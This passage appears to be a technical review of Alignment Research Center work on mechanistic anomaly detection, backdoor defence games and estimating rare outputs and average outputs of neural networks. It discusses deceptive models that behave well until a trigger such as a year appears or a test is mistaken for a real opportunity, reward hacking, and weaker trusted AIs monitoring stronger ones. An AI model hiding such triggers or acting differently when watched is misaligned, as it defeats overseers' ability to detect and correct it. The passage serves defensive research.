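Results differed greatly between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. On judging whether a review was positive, the average over all detectors was 0.53 for Llama and 0.49 for Mistral, about the same as guessing, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. On some other tasks Llama had barely learned the quirk, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better tests.

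They couldn't say whether the lower scores on Llama are part of a trend of more capable models being harder to monitor, or are specific to these two models. Earlier work by other researchers had instead found that anomaly detection got easier as models grew. Experiments on larger models could help settle this.

### How close the experiments came to ARC's idea

In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk from the same period, Neyman (2023) explained why ARC didn't want to rely on looking for outliers among a model's activations. In its simple form, that method treats every direction of variation as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It can also miss an anomaly that appears only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC wanted to find the features that cause the model to do well on trusted data, then predict its reward on a new input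 from those features alone. If the model gets a high reward that these features don't predict, it is succeeding for something other than the usual reason.

By this standard, the experiments at Redwood and EleutherAI tested cruder substitutes for the idea, because none of their detectors began with an explanation of why the model did well. Roger and colleagues describe how a "robot" that fully understood how the predictor works on trusted inputs might help detect tampering, but neither they nor ARC had such a robot.

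The detectors in the lower half of the table are the closest to Neyman's description, because they estimate how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) contributes to the model's answer. They did worse overall than detectors that used activations directly, but in a number of cases they did modestly better than chance where the activation-based detectors did no better than chance. Different kinds of activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, while the correlation with a detector based on effects was only 0.60. How a model uses its activations therefore seems to carry some extra information, but Johnston and colleagues got no improvement by simply combining the two.

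The mixed results are evidence about outlier detection. They would count against ARC's proposal only if an explanation-based detector had to fail wherever these detectors do, which nobody has shown. The high scores from 2023 are equally weak evidence for the proposal.

Some of the experimenters chose this division of labour deliberately. Erik, writing on the forum LessWrong for a group of collaborators, presented their work as a complement to ARC's theory. They planned to build steadily harder benchmarks and better detectors without first looking for a principled definition of a "reason".

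*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure whether a model handles two inputs by the same mechanism. It uses influence functions to estimate how far the model's behaviour on the two inputs depends on the same weights. If the model's behaviour on a new input depends on mostly different weights from its behaviour on the trusted inputs, it is probably using a different mechanism. This measure is closer to ARC's question than distance between activations, because it concerns how the model produces its output. But it still compares one input with others, whereas ARC wanted an explanation of why the model does well on the trusted inputs.

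### Backdoors as a theoretical substitute

ARC's own work on the problem went in a more mathematical direction. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. ARC had suggested in 2022 that backdoors would make a clean test for anomaly detection, because the model then has two distinct mechanisms and it is easy to check whether a detector has found the right one. People can also create backdoors in even very tiny models, ARC noted. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which ARC expected to be far easier than determining beforehand whether a model has a backdoor.

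In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), ARC researchers turned this into a formal game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one input, the trigger, but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance. A class of functions is *defendable* if the defender can win with high enough probability.

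A defender who can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples can also efficiently defend that class. The defender learns the function again from its outputs on random inputs, then checks whether the learned version agrees with the altered one on the suspicious input. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. But under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size, because an attacker could hide the trigger by scrambling the circuit.

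In his 2024 survey for the Alignment Research Center, Hilton treats the game as an analogy. A model without a backdoor corresponds to one that stays aligned on unfamiliar inputs, the backdoor defence corresponds to telling mechanisms apart, and defences that use the function's internal structure correspond to heuristic explanations. One important difference is that a deceptive model need not misbehave on a randomly chosen input, so a defence that relies on the game's random choice of input might not work against it.

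The results are theorems about classes of functions, so an experiment on a frontier model couldn't have changed them. They show that a version of the problem can be stated precisely and sometimes solved. They do not define what it means for a model to succeed "for the normal reason", because in the game the abnormal behaviour is whatever the attacker changed.

### The idea in 2026

Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). But he reports that nobody has turned this hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. He "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues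 remain optimistic, but ARC is working first on explaining why models perform well at all.

This leaves the proposal in much the same state as in 2022, when ARC said it lacked an adequate notion of explanation. A larger model would not have supplied one, because if researchers can't say what counts as the same reason in a network with 350 million parameters, they can't say it for one with a trillion, and they would have more weights to search. The experiments don't suggest that size was the main obstacle, since detection worked about equally well across the 2023 models and, in 2025, less well on the more capable of the two models.

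Larger models could have supplied better examples. The quirks and most of the tampering in these datasets were artificial, and Johnston and colleagues warn that the detectors' performance could fall to chance on real tasks. A capable model that learns on its own to cheat on its tests is a natural example of getting good results for a bad reason. ARC could use such examples to reject a proposed definition that doesn't distinguish cheating from honest work, but first someone has to propose a definition precise enough to test.

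## Estimating rare outputs in small language models

Low-probability estimation doesn't require anyone to define a "normal reason", which was the difficulty that held up mechanistic anomaly detection. Once researchers specify the inputs, the model and the event they are worried about, the event has a definite probability, and they can check an estimate against it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from September 2024, gives this as one reason for working on the problem.

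A month later ARC published its first empirical paper, which is also the closest it has come to studying real language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four methods of estimating how often a small model produces an output too rare to find by sampling. Gabriel Wu was a visiting researcher at ARC. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

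### Why one in a billion matters

Rare behaviours matter partly because a widely used model handles so many inputs. A rare behaviour may also become common after release if the kinds of input change, especially if the model behaves well only on inputs that look like tests.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that infers the year from every input. It does exactly what its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. The developers could try to trigger the change by putting false dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details didn't fit and conclude that it was being tested.

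Low-probability estimation would make the developers' task easier. They don't know who will be president in 2032, but they could randomise the name and every other detail they are unsure of. Nearly all the resulting articles would look fake, but a tiny fraction might convince the model. If a method could detect from the model's internals that the bad behaviour has some probability on this distribution (the rule for generating the articles), the developers could train the model to lower that probability without having to find a convincing article.

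A rough estimate might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes one whenever it mistakes a test for a real opportunity. Even if it makes that mistake only once in a trillion times, it should take catastrophic actions far more often than a harmless model.

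Someone still has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. ARC doesn't know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe but is almost never set off by a useful model. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's actions, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger system. This fails if there are catastrophic actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognising and the stronger one knows this.

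The choice of inputs is also difficult. David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, discusses one of Christiano's old examples in *Low Probability Estimation*. In it, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored. Any distribution developers could write down today would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of bad behavior would be too small to train against. Hilton suggests describing some distributions indirectly, for instance as all the inputs that satisfy a certain equation, even if developers can't produce such an input, but they would still have to think of the trigger. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that such cases need a more sophisticated method, and nobody has proposed one.

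### A catastrophe called "tree"

Wu and Hilton replaced the catastrophe with a rare event that is easy to check: a language model outputting one particular *token*, such as "tree". Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads text as. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, for how well it would continue the text, and in this experiment it always output the token with the highest logit.

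The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two or four layers. Hilton estimated very roughly that they had a million parameters. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions of inputs. One consisted of random hexadecimal characters, another of English words in random order, and a third of pieces of Python code ending in a colon. Inputs from a fourth started with a statement that he or she screamed, followed by capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, they drew each token independently, so the inputs were mostly gibberish.

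For each distribution, they randomly chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established these probabilities by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. The table shows what we can expect sampling to find with each number of runs.

| True probability | Expected occurrences in 65,536 runs | Chance of seeing at least one | Expected occurrences in 4.3 billion runs |
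|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.66 | 48% | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0066 | 0.65% | 430 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000066 | 0.0066% | 4.3 |

If an output has a probability of one in a billion, sampling has about one chance in 15,000 of producing it at all. When the output doesn't appear, the estimate is zero, the same as it would be for an output with a probability of one in a trillion. Even with a billion runs, there would be a 37% chance that a one-in-a-billion output never appeared. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also rough, because each is based on about four occurrences.

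The brute-force step was a practical reason to use tiny models. Hilton explained that the team could do so many runs once because this was a toy situation. A model with a trillion parameters would need roughly a million times as much computation for each run if it used them all. Without reference values, the team could not have scored the methods.

An ordinary squared error would hardly register the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton therefore used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio *r* of the estimated and true probabilities:

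*r* − ln *r* − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate that is off by a factor of two scores 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the direction, and one off by a factor of ten scores 1.4 or 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates *x* with a fitted curve, *ax*ᶜ + *b*.

This adjustment removes the penalty for estimates that are always too high or too low by the same factor. The scores therefore reflect how well a method distinguishes rarer outputs from less rare ones more than how accurate its raw estimates are. The adjustment also means that plain sampling, which usually gave an estimate of zero, scored about as well as guessing the same constant for every token.

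### Searching for inputs that produce the output

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common. To correct for this, they weight each input that produces the target token by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the input's probability in the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the new one.

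As an invented example, suppose a model outputs "tree" only when two particular tokens appear in two particular positions, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing there. The true probability of "tree" is then 10⁻⁸. Under a new distribution that raises both chances to one half, the model outputs "tree" in a quarter of runs. Each of those runs is given a weight of (0.0001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the others count as zero, so the expected average is 10⁻⁸. A few dozen runs are enough to get close to the true probability.

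The hard part is finding a good new distribution. If it concentrates on one way of producing the output and neglects the others, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a neglected input will turn up and add an enormous amount to it. Hilton's ideal distribution would make all the inputs that produce the output more common by about the same factor.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token separately. The gradient of the target's logit gives a linear estimate of how much that logit would change if a certain token stood in a certain position. ITGIS averages these estimates over many inputs to get a score *s*, and makes the helpful tokens more likely:

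*qᵢ*(*xᵢ*) ∝ *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*) · exp(*sᵢ*(*xᵢ*)/*T*).

Here *i* is the position and *T* is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the new distribution more heavily on the helpful tokens. ITGIS ignores combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, changing the odds of each token separately is a poor way to reach those inputs.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, using the target's logit *Mₜ*(*x*):

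*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*Mₜ*(*x*)/*T*).

The method can't draw inputs from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement for the token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its probability under *q*. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that finds prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

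### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds at least one input that produces the target. The other two methods, which ARC calls *activation extrapolation*, don't need to find such an input. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often the model would output the target under that distribution.

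*Gaussian logit difference* is the simple baseline. For each input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one, then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the gap would be zero. A curve fitted to typical inputs can be badly wrong about extreme ones. When the team tried to model the logits with bell curves, the tails of the distribution didn't follow the shape of the middle.

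*Quadratic logit decomposition* came out of that failure. It keeps the activations the model really produced and recombines them:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record its activations just before the last step, which turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target token, and take its direction.
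4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Treat *a* and *b* as independent, pair every *a* with every *b*, and work out what fraction of the *n*² pairs would produce the target.

Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle, then adding a blue triangle and a red circle to the collection. The 65,536 recorded activations give about 4.3 billion pairs, the same as the number of brute-force runs. Sorting the values of *a* first lets the method count the successful pairs without checking each one, in little more time than it takes to go through the list once.

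In the best case, an output with a probability of one in a billion comes from two independent halves, *a* and *b*, that each have a probability of about one in 30,000 and will each probably turn up in 65,536 runs. This requires *a* and *b* to contribute about equally to the target's success. If an extreme value of *a* is responsible on its own, the method has to observe that value, just as sampling would. The rescaling makes *a* and *b* uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other in more complicated ways, and collecting more activations can't correct an error from wrongly assuming independence.

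### The ranking and how much it counts against ARC

Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, had lower losses than quadratic logit decomposition, which beat Gaussian logit difference. Gaussian logit difference was barely better than guessing the best constant, so it hardly improved on plain sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The losses also varied considerably between the eight distributions.

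Quadratic logit decomposition was the method closest to ARC's agenda, because it rests on a presumption of independence. Matolcsi therefore calls ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* a negative result for ARC's methods. Someone replying in the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* agrees, but adds that first experiments aren't conclusive. The paper acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods exist and might have beaten the two it tested, which would have widened the gap. The researchers didn't implement them because they were more excited about activation extrapolation.

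Quadratic logit decomposition, however, is a weak example of ARC's ideas. When an audience member asked Hilton in what sense it looked inside the model at all, he conceded that the methods ARC hoped for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last one, and it starts by sampling. Its worse performance is good evidence against this shortcut but much weaker evidence against mechanistic estimates in general.

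ARC already knew of a serious problem with the obvious way to use all the layers. That method fits a distribution to the first layer's activations, calculates what the distribution implies for the second layer, and continues to the output. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true average output is 1. The method doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5. ARC concluded that an estimator has to consider the layers together.

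Importance sampling worked better for the tokens in Wu and Hilton's experiment, but ARC still expects methods that don't search for inputs to do better when inputs that produce the bad output are too hard to find. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits that is easy to compute but practically impossible to work backwards from. Importance sampling would fail because it would have to find an input that gives a chosen string. Treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that string. The example shows that such cases exist, but not that training produces them.

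ARC also hopes that extrapolated estimates will be more useful in training, because they wouldn't depend on finding inputs that cause the bad output. To lower an importance-sampling estimate, developers have to find such inputs and train the model on them, which is essentially the adversarial training they already do.

### Why ARC went smaller

After this experiment ARC moved to simpler networks because, according to Hilton, a trained model contains a great deal of structure, and a mechanistic estimator has to find and use all of it. A network with random weights has none, so ARC could look for the best possible algorithm there, prove how well it works, and add structure gradually. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that ARC has since beaten sampling on rare events in random networks.

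Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), studied a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on a simple algorithmic task. Almost any tiny change to the network's weights leaves all its answers the same, so gradient descent can't improve accuracy directly, and people normally train on a substitute score called cross-entropy. Wu trained on a deductive estimate of the accuracy instead, and often got better results. He considers this the first compelling experimental case in which deductive estimates beat traditional machine-learning methods.

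A larger model probably wouldn't have improved the result for ARC's method, quadratic logit decomposition, in the 2024 experiment. The method already did worse than the search-based methods on models with one to four layers, and by Hilton's reasoning a larger trained model would have more structure for it to miss. However, the experiment didn't include a rare output that searching couldn't find, which is the case where ARC expects to do better. Researchers could test that case without a frontier model by planting a hidden trigger in a small one.

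The experiment was also far from the behaviour ARC worries about. If developers feared one particular token, they could block it, whereas a dangerous plan might extend over thousands of tokens and involve the outside world. Wu and Hilton's framework can describe more complicated events, such as the model writing buggy code, which could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. But defining an event formally doesn't make its probability easier to estimate.

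Matolcsi illustrates this with the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words that end in a threat to kill the user. He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. He reports that ARC usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". This standard has two possible meanings, and he says he still can't explain one of them, though he tried hard to understand the standard while he was at ARC. The other is the probability that a scheming model itself assigns to its signal, and extracting that brings ARC back to the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

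### Rare behaviour in larger models

Other researchers have estimated rare behaviour in larger models without a mechanistic method. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of measurements. The researchers fit a distribution to the most extreme results in an evaluation and use it to forecast how bad the worst cases will be when people send the model many more queries.

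Such a forecast assumes that the tail continues as it began and that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the evaluation. The paper doesn't study what happens when the queries change, and its researchers warn that attackers may adapt to the model. They also criticise the alternative of searching for bad behaviour, because researchers can find cases too rare to occur in practice or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

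In 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once. The researchers made an unsafe version of the model by *activation steering* (altering its activations as it runs) and sampled answers from it. This version gave harmful answers much more often, and the researchers weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. They say the estimates can also help predict risks after release.

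Wu and Hilton use random inputs and a deterministic model, while Angell and colleagues fix the query and let the output vary. The difference is mathematically small because, as Hilton points out, the random choices can be treated as part of the input. Angell and colleagues' method uses the model's internals, but only to obtain harmful answers that it then counts, so it belongs with the methods that beat ARC's in 2024.

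These papers show that developers can already estimate some rare behaviour in large models by sampling more cleverly. That weakens one possible justification for ARC's move to simpler networks, that such estimates aren't yet possible. The papers also raise the standard for ARC, because a mechanistic estimate that does better than plain sampling may still do worse than a good importance sampler. But neither method would solve Hilton's example. If the model waits for 2032, today's queries contain no sign of the change for a forecast to extrapolate. Developers could use importance sampling to find, correctly, that a harmful answer to one of today's queries is practically impossible, and still not know what the model will do in 2032.

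## Random networks: estimating average output without sampling

ARC's 2025 goal was to match the accuracy of sampling, and it first tried to do this on random networks. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimate can always match sampling. This conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, specifies how accurate the estimate must be and how long it may take.

### The matching sampling principle

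In the version that the Alignment Research Center endorses, a network with weights *θ* takes a context *c* and an ordinary input *x*, and outputs *M*(*θ*, *c*, *x*). The task is to estimate the network's average output over all *x* for a given *c*. An estimator *G* receives the weights, the context, a tolerance *ε*, and advice *π* that explains the network's structure. The tolerance determines how accurate the estimate must be and how long *G* may take.

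According to the principle, every architecture has such an estimator. For every possible setting of the weights there is also some advice, at most a fixed multiple as long as the weights themselves, that lets the estimator meet these requirements at every tolerance:

1. Its running time is at most a constant times that of 1/*ε*² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the error of sampling with 1/*ε*² runs.
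3. It is mechanistic.

If *μ*(*c*) and *v*(*c*) are the mean and variance of the network's output in context *c*, and E is an average over contexts, the second requirement is

E[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − *μ*(*c*))²] ≤ *ε*² · E[*v*(*c*)].

With *ε* = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as 10,000 random samples.

The advice can't depend on the context, so it can't simply state the answer. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts and may fail in some. Neyman explains that a context could be a computer program for the network to run, and advice that is the same for every context can't explain how the hardest of these programs behaves.

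ARC expects the principle to hold because knowing the structure can save an enormous amount of sampling, as with Neyman's three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Overlooking structure leads to errors. Suppose a circuit reads three random bits and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 and the last two are both 1. An estimator that treats these two halves as independent gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because the halves share a bit. Given advice that identifies the shared bit, the estimator could correct its answer without running the circuit.

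ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure for an estimator to exploit. In Neyman's circuit where only ten input bits matter, an estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of the 1,024 possible settings of those bits, and its error will be only somewhat smaller than sampling's. Neyman expects that an estimator that matches sampling even in such cases would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle of matching sampling doesn't imply this, but ARC's hopes of estimating catastrophic behaviour depend on it.

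Wilson Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. If it is true, someone could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

Nobody can prove or refute the principle because "mechanistic" is undefined. ARC's researchers mostly agree on what counts as mechanistic, but they have met borderline cases. In some experiments, they calculated the average value of a curve over normally distributed inputs from its values at 100 chosen points. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later.

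### Products of random conditions

The first problem ARC solved under this standard was to estimate, for *k* random directions in a space of *n* dimensions, the fraction of all directions that lie within 90 degrees of every one of them. With one direction, the fraction is a half. With two, it depends on the angle between them, and is a quarter if they are at right angles and a third if they are 60 degrees apart. The average over all random choices is 2⁻ᵏ, and the task is to estimate how far the fraction for a particular set of directions differs from that average. The problem is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros.

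A sampler would draw random directions and count how many meet all *k* conditions. ARC represents the conditions as a product of *k* factors, each of which is 1 when a direction meets one condition and 0 when it doesn't. Its algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. It then calculates the exact average of the final polynomial to estimate the fraction of directions that meet every condition. With more computing time, it can use higher-degree polynomials, which fit better.

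Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/*ε*⁴, while sampling takes only 1/*ε*². The researchers roughly matched the speed of sampling by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits normally distributed inputs.

ARC then extended the method to similar problems, such as estimating how often a random assignment of true and false satisfies a random logical formula, and estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. The permanent is like the determinant without the alternating signs. ARC published this work in 2026 as a set of relatively general methods for estimating averages of random products. In the 2025 account, the geometric problem was still unsolved for directions chosen by a learning algorithm, and for most cases in which some directions are more likely than others.

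### Cumulants in a network small enough to check by hand

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows each multiplication by the weights with a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A mechanistic estimator can start from the distribution of the inputs and work out the distribution of the activations layer by layer.

The full distribution of hundreds of activations is too large to store, so ARC's method, which it calls *cumulant propagation*, keeps only the distribution's cumulants up to a certain order. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how far two activations rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations' distribution departs from normality. For a single activation, the third-order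 cumulant shows whether its distribution is lopsided, and the fourth mostly reflects how often it takes extreme values.

A tiny network shows what each order contributes. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

output = ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂).

An estimator that tracks only means treats every quantity as if it always equalled its mean. Both sums have mean 0, and ReLU(0) is 0, so it estimates the output as 0. This is too low because ReLU sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones.

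An estimator that also tracks variances does much better. The sums *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ each have variance 2, and they are independent of each other. When a normally distributed quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, its average after ReLU is *σ*/√(2π). So *h*₁ and *h*₂ each have mean 1/√π, or about 0.564, and their variance works out at 1 − 1/π, or about 0.682. The difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 1.363. If we treat it as normally distributed too, the estimate for the output is

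√1.363 / √(2π) ≈ 0.466.

The true average is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error comes from the last step, because *h*₁ − *h*₂ isn't normally distributed. A quarter of the time both sums are negative and the difference is exactly zero, whereas a normal distribution would give that exact value zero probability.

The third cumulant of the difference is zero because its distribution is symmetric. Its fourth cumulant is about 2.24, and the corresponding correction multiplies the estimate by

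1 − 2.24/(24 × 1.363²) ≈ 0.95.

| What the estimator tracks | Estimate of the average output |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.466 |
| Means, variances and the fourth cumulant | 0.442 |
| True value | 0.399 |

The fourth cumulant removes about a third of the remaining error, and higher cumulants are meant to correct more of it. This network is a hard case for its size because *h*₁ − *h*₂ combines only two numbers. When a layer has hundreds of units, each unit in the next layer adds hundreds of numbers with random weights. These sums are close to normally distributed, so their higher cumulants are small.

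### The algorithm for wide networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for random MLPs with *n* units in every layer. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*. Given the weights of one such network, the algorithm estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network. Most theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights, so it gives no estimate for a particular network.

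In terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights serve as the context and the advice is empty, so the work doesn't test whether good explanations exist for networks with structure.

The researchers first choose *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
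2. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the function by a polynomial that fits well for the unit's estimated mean and variance. It uses this to update the cumulants and drops the terms that should be small.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

In the third step, the algorithm can drop powers of the covariance between two different units. That covariance is usually around 1/√*n* in a wide random network, so its powers shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink, so the researchers separately handle cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. When *K* is odd, they also track one summary number of the next order. Without these two changes, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the algorithm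 couldn't compete with sampling.

The tables of cumulants grow fast. At a width of 256, there are nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering of the units. The researchers found a compressed form for cumulants of third order and above that gives the same answer and, in wide networks, reduces computing time by about a factor of *n*.

Their main theorem concerns this compressed version. To reach an average squared error of *ε*², sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², because each run takes about *n*² operations. The algorithm needs time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which saves a factor equal to the width. The theorem depends on several conditions:

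- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The non-linear functions are polynomials, so the proof doesn't cover ReLU, although the researchers believe it can.
- The target *ε*² is at most about 1/*n*², but doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of the width.

For larger errors, they prove only that the basic version matches sampling up to a constant factor. The theorem also has unspecified constants that grow with depth, so it guarantees an advantage over sampling only when a network is wide enough.

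### Gains in shallow networks, losses in deep ones

The experiments tested how wide the networks need to be. Wu and colleagues used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They compared the methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used.

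At width 256, the compressed algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the algorithm did in shallow networks.

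Depth hurts because each layer adds to the error in the estimated cumulants. The researchers conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most a constant times

(*L*/*n*)ᴷ,

where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With *K* = 4, doubling the depth would multiply the error by about 16. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth at all. In narrow networks the algorithm performed poorly, and tracking more cumulants could make it worse.

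Counting operations also makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. On real hardware, it still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but its speed relative to sampling was generally worse than the operation counts suggested, because a small share of its operations ran in inefficient code and took most of the time. The researchers expect better programming to fix this.

To study rare events, they replaced the last ReLU in a network with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of passing the test. The algorithm tracked third-order cumulants and used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives for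 probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million, and below that no method did much better than guessing zero.

The second most accurate method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the test, then calculated the probability from those. Calculating the third cumulants from the weights was therefore more accurate than measuring them. This supports ARC's approach better than Wu and Hilton's experiment on language models did. But the alternatives didn't include the two search-based forms of importance sampling that won in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that cumulants would beat them.

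### Trained weights, depth and real data

Trained networks are no longer random, and Wu and colleagues made a first attempt at handling them with *mechanistic distillation*. Distillation means training one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. Here the teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with 4 hidden layers. Ordinary training estimates the difference between their outputs from a batch of samples and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The mechanistic version calculates the difference from the two networks' means and covariances.

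Training the student this way worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. One possible reason is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random with every step. Another possible reason is that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time, while sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel out.

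The researchers propose separating trained weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a remainder they can still treat as random. They expect to need a record of training to find the structured part, and they leave the details to future work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it had made some progress by late 2025 on a narrower case, in which the network has one very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even here, because it drops high-order cumulants, which in the worst case may be the largest. ARC's alternative approximates the network by a polynomial, receives the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and then has to sum an infinite series built from them. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For less extreme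 shapes, ARC was still looking for a fast enough method.

Even for random MLPs, nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or in a narrow network as the required error approaches zero. Random recurrent networks should be much harder, because they apply the same weights at every step and this repetition can produce interesting structure by chance.

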